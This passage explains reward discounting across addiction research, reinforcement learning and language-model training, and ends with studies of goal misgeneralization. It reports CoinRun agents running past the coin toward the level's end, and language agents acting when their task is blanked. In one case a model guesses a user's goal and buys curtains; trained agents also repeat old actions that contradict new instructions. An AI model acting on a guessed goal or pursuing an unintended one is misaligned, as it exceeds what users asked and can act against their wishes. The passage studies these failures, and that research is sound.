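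Changing the reward can help distinguish craving from steep discounting. Hunger should make someone impatient for biscuits but not for money, and the impatience should fade after dinner. Zhang and colleagues allow for exceptions, since a strong need for one reward sometimes makes others more appealing and may also lower the discount factor γ.

### A prediction error that never goes away

Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction, first published in 1993, applies the same idea to drugs. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on* (2024), drugs can make the dopamine systems of vulnerable people oversensitive for a long time. Cues for the drug then trigger a stronger desire for it, even if the person enjoys it no more than before.

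If so, individuals who are unusually drawn to cues might be more prone to addiction. The evidence is mixed. In *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior*, rats that tended to approach reward cues were no more motivated to get cocaine than other rats, and no more persistent in seeking it. But they were less willing to stop when the researchers punished them for taking it.

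Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), put the fault in learning instead. A fully expected reward normally leaves no prediction error, but cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine chemically, however expected they are. If the brain treats that dopamine as a prediction error, it will keep concluding that the drug was better than expected. Redish added a term D for the drug's effect to the TD error:

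δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

The error can therefore never fall below D. The table compares juice worth 10 with a drug that is also worth 10 but has a D of 2. Each error again changes the value by half the error's size, and nothing of value follows either reward.

| Times received | Error, juice | Value, juice | Error, drug | Value, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | 9 |
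| 3 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 9.7 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 107.5 |

At first the drug is only slightly more attractive than the juice. Its value then rises by 1 with every dose, while the value of the juice levels off at 10. If Redish had added D to the ordinary error without the minimum, the drug's value would have levelled off too, at 12.

The model explains why casual use might turn into addiction without any change in the drug or the brain's sensitivity to it. It also predicts that users become less responsive to price. In Redish's simulations, raising the cost reduced drug-taking only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. The simulated user looks short-sighted because the drug's stored value is too high, not because the user discounts the future steeply. A more patient learner with the same fault would also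 overvalue the drug.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value would grow without limit, because the brain tends to compensate for a drug's effects. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, all the values stayed finite and the simulations gave similar results.

### The test the model failed

Redish's model predicts that drugs should not show blocking, the effect that Kamin found in rats. In the table, the error for fully expected juice is 0, so a light added alongside the old cue gains no value. The error for the drug is still 2, so the light should gain value.

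Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007, and the animals did show blocking. Redish acknowledged in a 2021 chapter that another experiment also went against the model. Rats learned that two levers gave the same dose of cocaine, then had access to only one of them, which now gave smaller doses. In the model even a small dose adds value, so the rats should have come to prefer this lever, but they didn't.

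Redish responds that most animals that take drugs don't become addicted, so the model may apply only to the minority that do. The best evidence for this comes from nicotine. In *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor*, rats could press a lever to switch on a cue they had learned about earlier. When the reward in training had been food, 59% of their presses were on the active lever if the cue was blocked, compared with 69% if it wasn't. With nicotine, there was no significant difference. Redish adds that most rats did show blocking with nicotine, and that the exceptions responded most strongly to the drug.

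This saves the model, but it can no longer predict a drug's effect on an animal unless researchers can first identify which animals are vulnerable. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* proposes a model that allows for blocking, in which abstract plans control drug-seeking at first and respond quickly to punishment, while a preference for the drug builds up at lower levels of control. This also fits the finding that animals ignore punishment only after long drug use.

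Choice experiments raise another problem for any theory in which dopamine alone makes a drug irresistible. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* reports that rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to intravenous cocaine, although cocaine raises dopamine much more. Yet when each reward requires more lever presses than the last, rats will work harder for cocaine than for saccharin. Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, which value cocaine differently. A minority of rats prefer cocaine in both tests.

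### Does steep discounting cause addiction?

Drugs give pleasure quickly and do most of their harm later, so someone who discounts delayed rewards steeply has more reason to take them. Liebenow and colleagues report that people dependent on opioids or cocaine discount more steeply than other people, including in tasks with real money. A craving for cocaine shouldn't by itself make someone impatient for money, so this suggests that discounting contributes something beyond craving. The evidence isn't conclusive, because money can buy cocaine, and a craving could therefore make someone want the money sooner.

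The comparison doesn't show whether steep discounting leads people to take drugs, drug use makes them discount more steeply, or a third factor, such as poverty, does both. Studies that follow people over time help a little. Among patients who completed a detoxification programme for cocaine, opioids, marijuana or amphetamines, those who discounted more steeply were more likely to relapse soon afterwards. But all of these patients were already addicted when researchers measured their discounting, so more severe addiction could have caused both the steeper discounting and the relapses.

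A better test is to change how people discount and see whether their drug use changes. One method is episodic future thinking, in which people imagine specific events in their own future. Redish cites studies in which this reduced both discounting and drug use. This is evidence that how people consider the future affects whether they take drugs. But imagining the future may also shift control towards planning, and Redish considers it an open question whether the change in discounting causes the drop in drug use. Drug use may also affect discounting, since some successful treatments make the steepest discounters more patient.

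People with addictions may also fail to learn about harm. In one study that Liebenow and colleagues describe, people dependent on heroin learned to obtain rewards as accurately as a control group but were worse at learning to avoid punishments. Someone with this difficulty could underestimate a drug's harm even if the harm came immediately.

### Is addiction a habit or a choice?

In 2005 Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins proposed that drug use begins as a goal-directed action and becomes a habit. Redish cites several outcome devaluation studies that support this view, in which cocaine, amphetamine or alcohol made animals' behaviour less sensitive to the value of its outcome. Payam Piray and colleagues later modelled how this could happen, with drugs disrupting the valuation of plans and speeding up habit learning.

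Lee Hogarth argued in 2020 that addiction is better understood as goal-directed choice under distress. On this view, people take drugs because they expect to feel better, and they expect more from the drug when they feel worse. Much drug-seeking does look deliberate. Redish gives the example of someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs, which isn't a well-practised routine. He also noted in 2004 that people offered a choice between cocaine and money take less cocaine as the sum increases, whereas a pure habit shouldn't respond to the alternative.

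There is also evidence that distress plays a role. Redish cites work suggesting that the emotional crash after a drug wears off is an important reason animals take more. Liebenow and colleagues note that people may keep taking a drug they no longer enjoy to get back to how they felt before.

The two views may describe different parts of the same behaviour. Finding a dealer takes planning, whereas a smoker may light a cigarette without noticing. Most of the evidence for habit comes from animals that repeat one simple action in one place, and de Wit and colleagues repeatedly failed to produce habits in people, which is a reason for caution about applying that evidence to all of addiction. But a response to price doesn't rule out habit, because a person can sometimes act out of habit and sometimes deliberately.

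Craving makes it harder to choose between these views, because it can influence a plan without being part of it. Holton and Berridge (2014), who take a position between compulsion and choice, argue that people can't control how their dopamine system responds to a cue but may still have some control over whether they act on it. This would help explain why, as Redish notes, people can crave a drug without relapsing. They can also relapse without craving it, so researchers need to test for craving separately.

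| Source of short-sighted behaviour | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Steep discounting | Vary the size and delay of the rewards | A large enough later reward wins, and one discount curve fits the choices even when bodily needs change |
| Habit | Make the outcome worthless after training, then allow the action without feedback | The action continues |
| Craving | Change the bodily state, then present the cue without the reward, and measure enjoyment separately | The pull of the cue changes before any new experience of the reward, or grows while enjoyment stays the same |

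## How do discounting and episode length shape what an agent learns?

Suppose a program is learning a game where it can collect either 3 points after 5 steps or 10 points after 100 steps, and collecting either reward ends the episode. Which reward it learns to pursue depends on the discount factor γ.

| Discount factor γ | Value of 3 points after 5 steps | Value of 10 points after 100 steps | What the agent learns to take |
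|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.85 | 3.66 | 10 points |
| 0.95 | 2.32 | 0.06 | 3 points |

The switch happens at a γ of about 0.987. Ending every episode after 50 steps would have the same effect as a low γ, because the agent would never receive the 10 points. Longer episodes would lead an agent trained with γ = 1 to take the 10 points, but would not change what an agent trained with γ = 0.95 does.

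A small change in γ doesn't always matter this much. *Why wait?* (2026) gives the best policy for an agent consuming a resource that grows when left alone. Suppose a store of food grows by 4% per step. If the agent's reward is the amount it eats, then at γ = 0.95 it should eat everything at once, because 0.95 × 1.04 is less than 1. At γ = 0.97 the product is more than 1, so it should put off eating forever. But if the reward is the logarithm of the amount eaten, so that each extra mouthful adds less than the last, the two agents should behave similarly, eating 5% and 3% of the store per step.

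### Why engineers discount

Economists treat the discount factor as a fact about someone's preferences. In reinforcement learning, it is often just a setting that makes training work, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

Without discounting, an agent that earns 1 point per step forever has an infinite return, and so does one that earns 2, so we can't tell from their returns which is doing better. Discounting keeps both returns finite. It also makes value estimates converge. Suppose two learners start with different guesses about the value of each state, at most 10 apart. Each update replaces every guess with the reward plus the discount factor γ times the guess for the next state, which multiplies the largest gap by at most γ. At γ = 0.9 the gap falls below 1 after 22 updates, and at γ = 0.99 after 230. At γ = 1, this argument doesn't guarantee that the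 gap will shrink.

Another reason is that distant rewards depend on many chance events. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that discounting generally reduces the variance they add. If luck adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to every reward, the variance of the return is 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.95. The agent with the lower γ therefore needs less experience to tell a good action from a lucky one.

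Designers who care about distant rewards may still train with a lower discount factor, γ. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for several TD methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularization term, a penalty that discourages a learner from fitting chance patterns in its data. In their experiments, how much this helped depended on the amount of data and its other properties. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that learn only from a fixed dataset. If the dataset is small or leaves out many situations, a lower γ gives a better guarantee of performance but biases the agent towards policies that would be best for a less patient agent.

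If the designers of the game above wanted the agent to earn the 10 points but trained it with a discount factor of 0.95 because they had little data, it would take the 3 points instead. Its impatience would then reflect the shortage of data rather than what the designers wanted.

### Why the usual method needs exponential discounting

Once TD learning has no prediction errors left to correct, its values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

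V(now) = r + γV(next)

The learner doesn't need to store when each later reward will come, because one more step of delay multiplies them all by the same discount factor, γ.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a learner can't work out a state's value from the next state's value alone. With k at 1 per step, rewards after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. A next state with a value of 10 might offer 10 points on arrival or 20 points one step later. One step earlier, the 10 points are worth 5 and the 20 points are worth about 6.7, even though the next state's value is 10 in both cases.

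Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, separate two properties that exponential discounting combines. Let D(s, t) be the weight that an agent at time s gives to a reward at time t. The recursion needs the weights to multiply, so that for any time u in between,

D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t)

The other property is that the weight depends only on the delay, not on the date. Under mild conditions, only exponential discounting has both properties.

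Mazur's hyperbola lacks the first property. With k at 0.1 per day, a 90-day delay has a weight of 1/10, but multiplying the weights for 60 days and 30 days gives 1/7 × 1/4, or 1/28. A rational person who faces an unknown risk of losing the reward, and grows more confident the longer it survives, lacks the second property. If the reward survives 60 days, that person gives the last 30 days a weight of 7/10, and 1/7 × 7/10 is 1/10, as the recursion requires. The Bellman equation still works for this person, but the value of a state now depends on how much time has passed, which makes it harder to compute.

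### What hyperbolic agents gain

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem by using Kurth-Nelson and Redish's idea of combining many exponential learners, but estimates all the values with a single neural network.

The first test used a toy world where the agent makes one choice, between paths of different lengths. Path 1 is 1 step long and gives 1 point, path 2 is 4 steps long and gives 2, path 3 is 9 steps long and gives 3, and so on. The risk of dying at each step is constant within an episode, but it varies between episodes and is hidden from the agent. The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best agent with a single γ. An agent with γ at 0.975 still picked the right path, and would have chosen wrongly only if that path had been closed or the choice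 had been different. When the risks followed a different distribution from the one the hyperbolic agent assumed, its advantage nearly disappeared, with an error of 0.235 against 0.266 for the single-γ agent.

The researchers then added their method to Rainbow, a strong program for learning Atari video games, and it improved the results in 14 of 19 games. A version that learned values for many discount factors but used only one of them to choose its actions did nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to have come from learning to predict over several horizons, not from hyperbolic choices. Schultheis and colleagues add that the method gives a fixed policy for each state, so it can't represent an agent whose preferences change as time passes.

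Their own method works in continuous time and accepts any discount function. It trains a neural network to estimate the value of each state at each moment, adjusting the network until its estimates satisfy a version of the Bellman equation that includes time. They found that hyperbolic discounting itself causes trouble in tasks that never end. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, so an agent that earns a point at every step has an infinite return despite discounting. For the return to be finite, either the discount curve has to fall faster than Mazur's or the task has to end.

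Ko and Huh abandon the recursion. Their program simulates many possible futures from the moment of decision, discounts the rewards from that moment, and chooses an action by calculating how the total would change if the agent's situation were slightly different. They tested it on a problem about how much of one's wealth to spend and invest under hyperbolic discounting, where the correct answer was the plan that a sophisticated agent would stick to. The program's average error in spending was 0.003, compared with 0.06 for the best competing method that solved equations and 0.47 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The comparison with PPO is uneven because Ko and Huh's program needs a simulator that it can differentiate, whereas PPO learns by trial and error.

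Even when the aim is to predict people, modelling their discounting as hyperbolic may not be worth the effort. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) simulates an app that decides when to remind people of a distant goal, such as recovering through physical therapy. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically. When the app had to learn how their surroundings worked, it did better if it modelled them with a well-chosen exponential rate than with the correct hyperbolic curve. The hyperbolic model predicted their values more accurately but missed more occasions when they needed a reminder. The simulations were small, and the researchers chose the exponential rate specifically to avoid missing such occasions.

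### One score for a whole answer

Most developers of language models avoid discounting by setting γ to 1 and give one reward at the end of each answer, as in *Hista and Numca* (2026), *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) and *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026). The return stays finite because every answer has a maximum length.

The training method then has to turn one score into thousands of small adjustments, one for each token. GRPO, a widely used method, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the results. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, give the formula:

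advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The advantage sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in an answer. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Every token in the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.5, and every token in the others gets −0.5. The first token counts as much as the last, so a mistake that the model later corrected gets the same credit as the correction. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

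When each answer receives only one reward, training, unlike TD learning, applies that reward to every step at once and at full strength. This gives the model no practice in weighing an earlier reward against a later one.

*Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) is one exception. It discounts each token according to how uncertain the model was up to that point, so a long stretch of predictable text reduces the weight of later tokens less than a short stretch of uncertain text does. The latest tokens therefore get the least weight, whereas ordinary discounting with γ below 1 and a single reward at the end gives the least credit to the earliest tokens, which are furthest from the reward.

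### Paying for speed

Developers who want shorter answers usually change the reward instead of γ. Yang and colleagues describe several ways to do this. ThinkPrune gives no reward to answers above a maximum length and lowers the maximum during training. DAPO subtracts a penalty that grows once an answer passes a length threshold. LCPO puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. The table uses made-up limits to show how differently such rules can treat a correct answer worth 1 point.

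| Length of the correct answer | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9999 per token | Cut-off at 8,000 tokens | Penalty rising from 0 at 8,000 tokens to 1 at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 tokens | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 9,000 tokens | 1 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.5 |

Discounting reduces the model's reward for each extra token it uses. With a cut-off, the model gets the same reward whether it uses 1,000 tokens or 4,000, as long as it stays within the limit, but it gets no reward if it goes over.

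Developers of agents that use tools disagree more about the discount factor, γ. These agents work in turns, each of which may include a search or a command. Ma and colleagues trained models on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps where a task might be to move one alarm and switch off two others. An attempt ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a turn limit. Under plain GRPO, an agent that fixes two of the three alarms gets the same score as one that only reads the list. Ma and colleagues instead reran the task's checks after every turn and rewarded the agent for each new check it passed.

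Ma and colleagues compared γ = 1 (no discount) with γ = 0.95 per turn, the default in an earlier method called GiGPO. Removing the discount raised the share of tasks completed by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points in models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. With the discount, the two smaller models made attempts that were 9% and 20% shorter than under GRPO. They learned to cut turns, including some they needed, and the losses were concentrated in medium and hard tasks. Ma and colleagues call this a length tax. The first turn gets 63% of the credit for success if an attempt takes 10 turns but only 23% if it takes 30, even if the task couldn't have been done in fewer.

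*PORTool* (2025) found the opposite. Its agents also learned to use tools, and of the four settings it compared, γ = 0.95 gave the most correct answers and the fewest tool calls. At γ = 1 the agents made more calls than necessary. The two findings are compatible if discounting mainly removed wasted steps in *PORTool* and useful steps in the other study. *PORTool* also applies γ to scores for individual steps, which it calculates differently, so the same γ may have a different effect.

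When γ has no useful effect, a limit on turns can replace it. *GEM* points out that setting γ below 1 doesn't give agents an incentive to finish early under GRPO, and that developers who use GRPO have adjusted the maximum number of turns instead. Within that limit, a late success counts as much as an early one, so training rewards persistence. In *MiroThinker* (2025), a recipe for research agents, the reward is a score for correctness minus a penalty for bad formatting, with no term for speed.

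Attempts can also get shorter for reasons that have little to do with a preference for speed. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a research agent that went from about 30 turns per question to 24 during training, and from about 18,000 tokens to 12,000, as it learned to stop repeating actions that led nowhere. The share of attempts that ran out of space fell from 28% to 2%, and the agent's performance improved.

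### Can an observer read patience off behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from an agent's behavior what rewards it is pursuing. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines how far this can succeed when the agent's discounting is not exponential.

Under hyperbolic discounting, agents with the same rewards and the same discount curve can behave differently. In an example from Skalse and Abate, the reward is −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit afterwards, with one step between each. With the discount parameter k at 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive agent buys the membership but doesn't exercise. A sophisticated agent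 foresees this and never buys it. Skalse and Abate also describe a resolute agent, which sticks to its original plan and exercises.

Their main result is that an observer can't fully determine an agent's rewards from its choices, even with unlimited data and knowledge of the discount curve and which of the three kinds of agent it is watching. For example, suppose someone gives rewards one step away half their weight, and usually chooses an unfamiliar activity over a treat worth 4 now. The activity might bring nothing now and 10 later, as studying might, which is worth 0 + 5 = 5. Or it might bring 7 now and −4 later, as a night of drinking might, which is worth 7 − 2 = 5. The person would choose the activity equally often in either case, so the observer couldn't tell which rewards it brings.

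The person's behaviour fits both sets of rewards, but an observer recommending what would be best at a more patient γ of 0.9 would give opposite advice depending on which set they assumed. Under one set, studying would be worth 9, so the person should study. Under the other, drinking would be worth 7 − 3.6 = 3.4, so the person should drink.

Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is common. In any environment with a fixed maximum length where the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state, it arises whenever two discount curves give the next step different weights relative to the present. For every possible set of rewards, there is then another set that produces the same behaviour under the first curve but different behaviour under the second. An observer who assumes the wrong γ for an exponential agent has the same problem, but could avoid it by using the agent's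 actual γ, whereas no single γ avoids it in every environment for a hyperbolic agent.

The theorem is about rewards, but it also limits what behaviour can show about patience. An observer who knows neither the rewards nor the discount curve knows even less than the observer in the example. Choices between stated sums of money avoid part of the problem because the experimenter sets the rewards. Schultheis and colleagues apply the same approach to longer tasks by assuming that the rewards are known and looking for moments when a decision maker switches from one action to another. The two actions must be equally valuable then, which narrows the possible discount curves.

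An observer can't assume that a trained agent values what its designers rewarded. Suppose an agent prefers a quick answer, which takes 2 turns and has a 60% chance of being right, to a careful one, which takes 10 turns and has an 80% chance. If a right answer is worth 1, the agent may discount that value by a factor of 0.95 per turn, which makes the quick answer worth 0.54 and the careful one 0.48. Or it may not discount at all but subtract 0.04 for each turn, which makes them worth 0.52 and 0.40. Doubling the value of a right answer would separate the two explanations. The discounting agent would still answer quickly, because both values would double. The agent that subtracts for each turn would now value the quick answer at 1.12 and the careful one at 1.20, so it would choose the careful one.

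## Do trained agents keep acting when the goal has changed?

An agent that answers quickly out of habit would keep doing so even if the reward for a right answer doubled, so an observer could mistake it for one that discounts future rewards. To avoid this mistake, we need to know whether the agent would act differently if the outcome lost its value. Researchers test this in rats with outcome devaluation.

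The test used on rats doesn't transfer directly to a program trained by reward alone. Suppose a program has learned to press a button for points, and its developers then freeze its weights and stop awarding points. If its only input is an image of the button, that input hasn't changed, so it will keep pressing. Every such program would fail, so the test would be useless. A fair version has to give the program a way to detect that the outcome has changed, then check whether it uses that information.

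### A model-free method can train something that looks like a planner

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave a small recurrent network a version of the two-step task, which psychologists use to study planning in people. The network carried information from one step to the next in its internal activity, and at every step it received its last action and last reward as input. In each episode, one of two rooms paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the network had to find out which was which.

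The researchers trained the network with a model-free method and fixed its weights before the test, but its choices still followed the model-based pattern. When it got a reward in the room that its first choice rarely led to, it tended to switch to the other first choice. It did no better than chance when the researchers removed the reward from its input.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) found the same pattern in eight separately trained networks, and proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in a similar way. They also gave the networks a task in which the chances of reward sometimes changed quickly and sometimes slowly. The networks learned faster when the chances changed quickly, at rates far above the 0.00005 used to train their weights. So an agent can learn within a task very differently from how its developers trained it, and model-free training doesn't guarantee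 that it will form habits.

But the two-step pattern is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed through simulations that model-free strategies can produce it too. An agent could store the rule "if room A has been giving rewards, go left; if room B has, go right". It would then switch after a reward in the unusual room, just as a planner would, without working out where either choice leads.

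Wang and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2016, and later work suggests that it matters. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained similar networks and compared their choices with several strategies. Trial by trial, the choices matched a strategy of inferring which room is currently good and looking up a stored response, rather than planning. The networks' internal activity also moved closer to this strategy with more training. This strategy is more flexible than an overtrained rat's lever pressing, since the agent still has to notice which room is currently good.

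An experimenter can make the stored rule fail by occasionally swapping which room each choice usually leads to, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. After a swap, the old rule sends the agent to the wrong room. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports a model-based pattern for a language model playing a text version of the task, but without such a check, that pattern also has more than one possible explanation.

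The 2018 experiments included a harder test that comes closer to devaluation. A network moved between 32 places whose connections never changed, but the rewards in those places changed in every episode. The network received the new rewards as input and had five steps to process them before it acted. On sets of rewards that were not in its training, it did nearly as well as possible, and better than an agent with a successor representation. This shows that the network used the information about the new rewards. The rewards had also changed throughout its training, so ignoring them would have reduced the reward it received in almost every episode.

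### Agents that run past the coin

Agents whose training never varies in this way can behave very differently. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

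An agent that isn't seeking coins may still pick up many of them, because they lie in its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

A little variety in training fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained on levels with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% also went for coins elsewhere. Another kind of agent in the *CoinRun* study kept learning in the changed levels without any reward, and it turned back for coins that the standard agent missed.

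The agent that runs past the coin seems to be pursuing a goal, though not the one its designers intended. Every level has different obstacles, so it can't simply repeat a fixed series of movements, and its behavior isn't a habit in the sense used for rats. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had always earned the same reward. Moving the coin doesn't make the end worthless, so it isn't a devaluation test. For that, researchers would have to remove the end's value and let the agent find that out.

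In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) changed the goal during training instead. Their agents learned to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a series of mazes. After 3 million steps, 96 of the agents trained for another 3 million with a different object as the goal. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

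After the goal changed, agents continued to favour the old goal's shape or colour, even when the new goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, that feature gained value, and agents valued the new goal's other feature much less than they would have otherwise. Similarly, in Kamin's rats, an old cue blocked learning about a new one.

However, these agents had little reason to give up the old goal. Their second set of mazes contained only the new object, so they could not learn that the old one no longer earned a reward. The results show that a goal can outlast the training that created it, but they leave open whether agents keep pursuing a goal after learning that it is worthless.

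### Language agents often act without a task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested language agents by changing one sentence of their instructions to give them a different goal. They did this in three text environments: a simulated household (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and an online shop (WebShop).

In their first test, they took 400 moments from the middle of real attempts and replaced the task with "xxxx". The models could still see their earlier actions, the current situation and, in most cases, a list of possible actions. The instructions allowed them to ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the science experiments and 94.6% in the shop. In the rest, it asked about the task. The other four models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and three Qwen models,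 acted in between 42% and 99% of responses, depending on the environment.

The models acted most often when the next step was obvious. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of such cases, such as when it had picked up an object and reached a place to put it. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted in only 28.9% of cases.

Some models wrote that the task was missing but continued anyway. For example, Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey on a product page for curtains. It wrote that it had not been given the user's goal, inferred from its earlier selection that the user probably wanted grey, and bought the curtains.

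This could be a sensible guess, because the earlier actions came from attempts at real tasks and so contained clues about what the user wanted. Whether guessing is a mistake depends on how much information is missing. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues damaged the instructions for whole episodes and let the model ask for what was missing. In the household tasks, "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol never asked, and still completed 90% of tasks, compared with 94.7% when it had the full instructions. In the science experiments, the damaged instructions might leave out which box to use for which result, and the model's success rate fell from 84% to 52%. It asked no questions in 59 of the 62 tasks that it completed with full instructions but failed with damaged ones.

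A misleading object can also influence an agent that can do its task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a small grid always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but a key that served no purpose also affected its behaviour.

None of this is outcome devaluation. In the "xxxx" test, the model didn't know what outcome the user wanted, much as a rat might forget what a lever was for, so no outcome had lost its value.

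### Repeating an action that no longer fits

Liu and colleagues' second test comes closer. They kept the situation and history the same but gave the model a new, complete task that made the next action from the original attempt wrong. Suppose the original shopper wanted a blue item and the next recorded action was to click on blue. The new task is to get a red one, which is available on the same page. If the model clicks on blue, it has repeated the old action. The researchers built 458 of these cases and checked that each new task was still achievable.

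The study tracked seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, through 800 updates of imitation training, in which a model learns to predict the responses in recorded attempts. Every training example was paired with its correct task. Repetition of the old action still rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In the household environment, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the old action in 2.6% of responses before training, 11.1% after 20 updates and 42.9% after 800. Ministral-8B had the largest increase, from 6% to 55%, while the larger Qwen3-32B rose from 1% to 18.9%.

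Some of the increase might only reflect better formatting, since Liu and colleagues counted unreadable responses as not repeating the action. But an untrained model should learn the format early, and most of the increase came after the first 20 updates.

Training on more varied tasks didn't prevent the problem. When Qwen3-8B was trained on all three environments together, its repetition rate in the household still rose from 0.6% to 7.2%. The rate was 14.3% after training on the household alone, so variety may have helped, though the two runs also differed in length.

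Liu and colleagues then trained the same model on examples that began by restating the task. Repetition still increased between the 20th update and the 800th. In one case, the model's new task was to put two phones in a safe, and it was holding a phone beside a drawer. It restated the task correctly, then put the phone in the drawer.

Their explanation is that a model can predict a recorded action either by checking what the task requires or by continuing the sequence of actions it sees. Both work equally well if the task and the history always agree, as they do in recorded attempts. CoinRun's agents had the same problem, because going to the end of the level worked as well as going to the coin.

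The mathematics of imitation training also resembles the model of habit as pure repetition. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For each recorded token, training pushes the scores in proportion to

a − p

For each token, a is 1 if it is the token in the recording and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gave it. The difference has the same form as the action prediction error in Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model, and neither depends on whether the action achieved anything. But the formula doesn't determine what counts as the same situation. A model could treat the same shop page with a new task as a different situation, and before fine-tuning these models mostly did.

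### What happened with reinforcement learning

Imitation gives a model no reward, so these results don't show how reward affects an agent. Liu and colleagues tested that effect on only one model, Qwen3-4B, which they trained with GRPO for 200 updates in each environment. The table shows how often it repeated the old action.

| Environment | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
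|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.5% |
| Science experiments | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Online shop | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% |

Repetition increased in all three environments after reinforcement learning. In the shop it more than tripled, although imitation had slightly reduced it there. We can't tell from the table which method is worse, because the two kinds of training differed in length and data. It's also hard to know how general the result is, because it comes from one small model. Still, it suggests that learning from reward doesn't by itself make an agent check its task. That may be because an agent in training has the same task for the whole episode, so its history rarely conflicts with its instructions.

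Liu and colleagues' remedy is to make the task matter during training. For each example, they measure how badly the model predicts the recorded response under the correct task and under a similar but different one. The measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model considers the response unlikely. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a ratio, ρ. They compare this with ρ₀, the same ratio in a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and add a penalty if it has fallen:

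penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

Suppose the figures start at 1.0 for the correct task and 1.5 for the other one, so ρ₀ is 1.5. If fine-tuning brings both down to 0.2, the model gives the response the same probability under either task, so the ratio is 1 and the penalty is about 0.12. If the figures fall to 0.2 and 0.3 instead, the ratio is still 1.5 and there is no penalty, even though the model has become much better at predicting the response.

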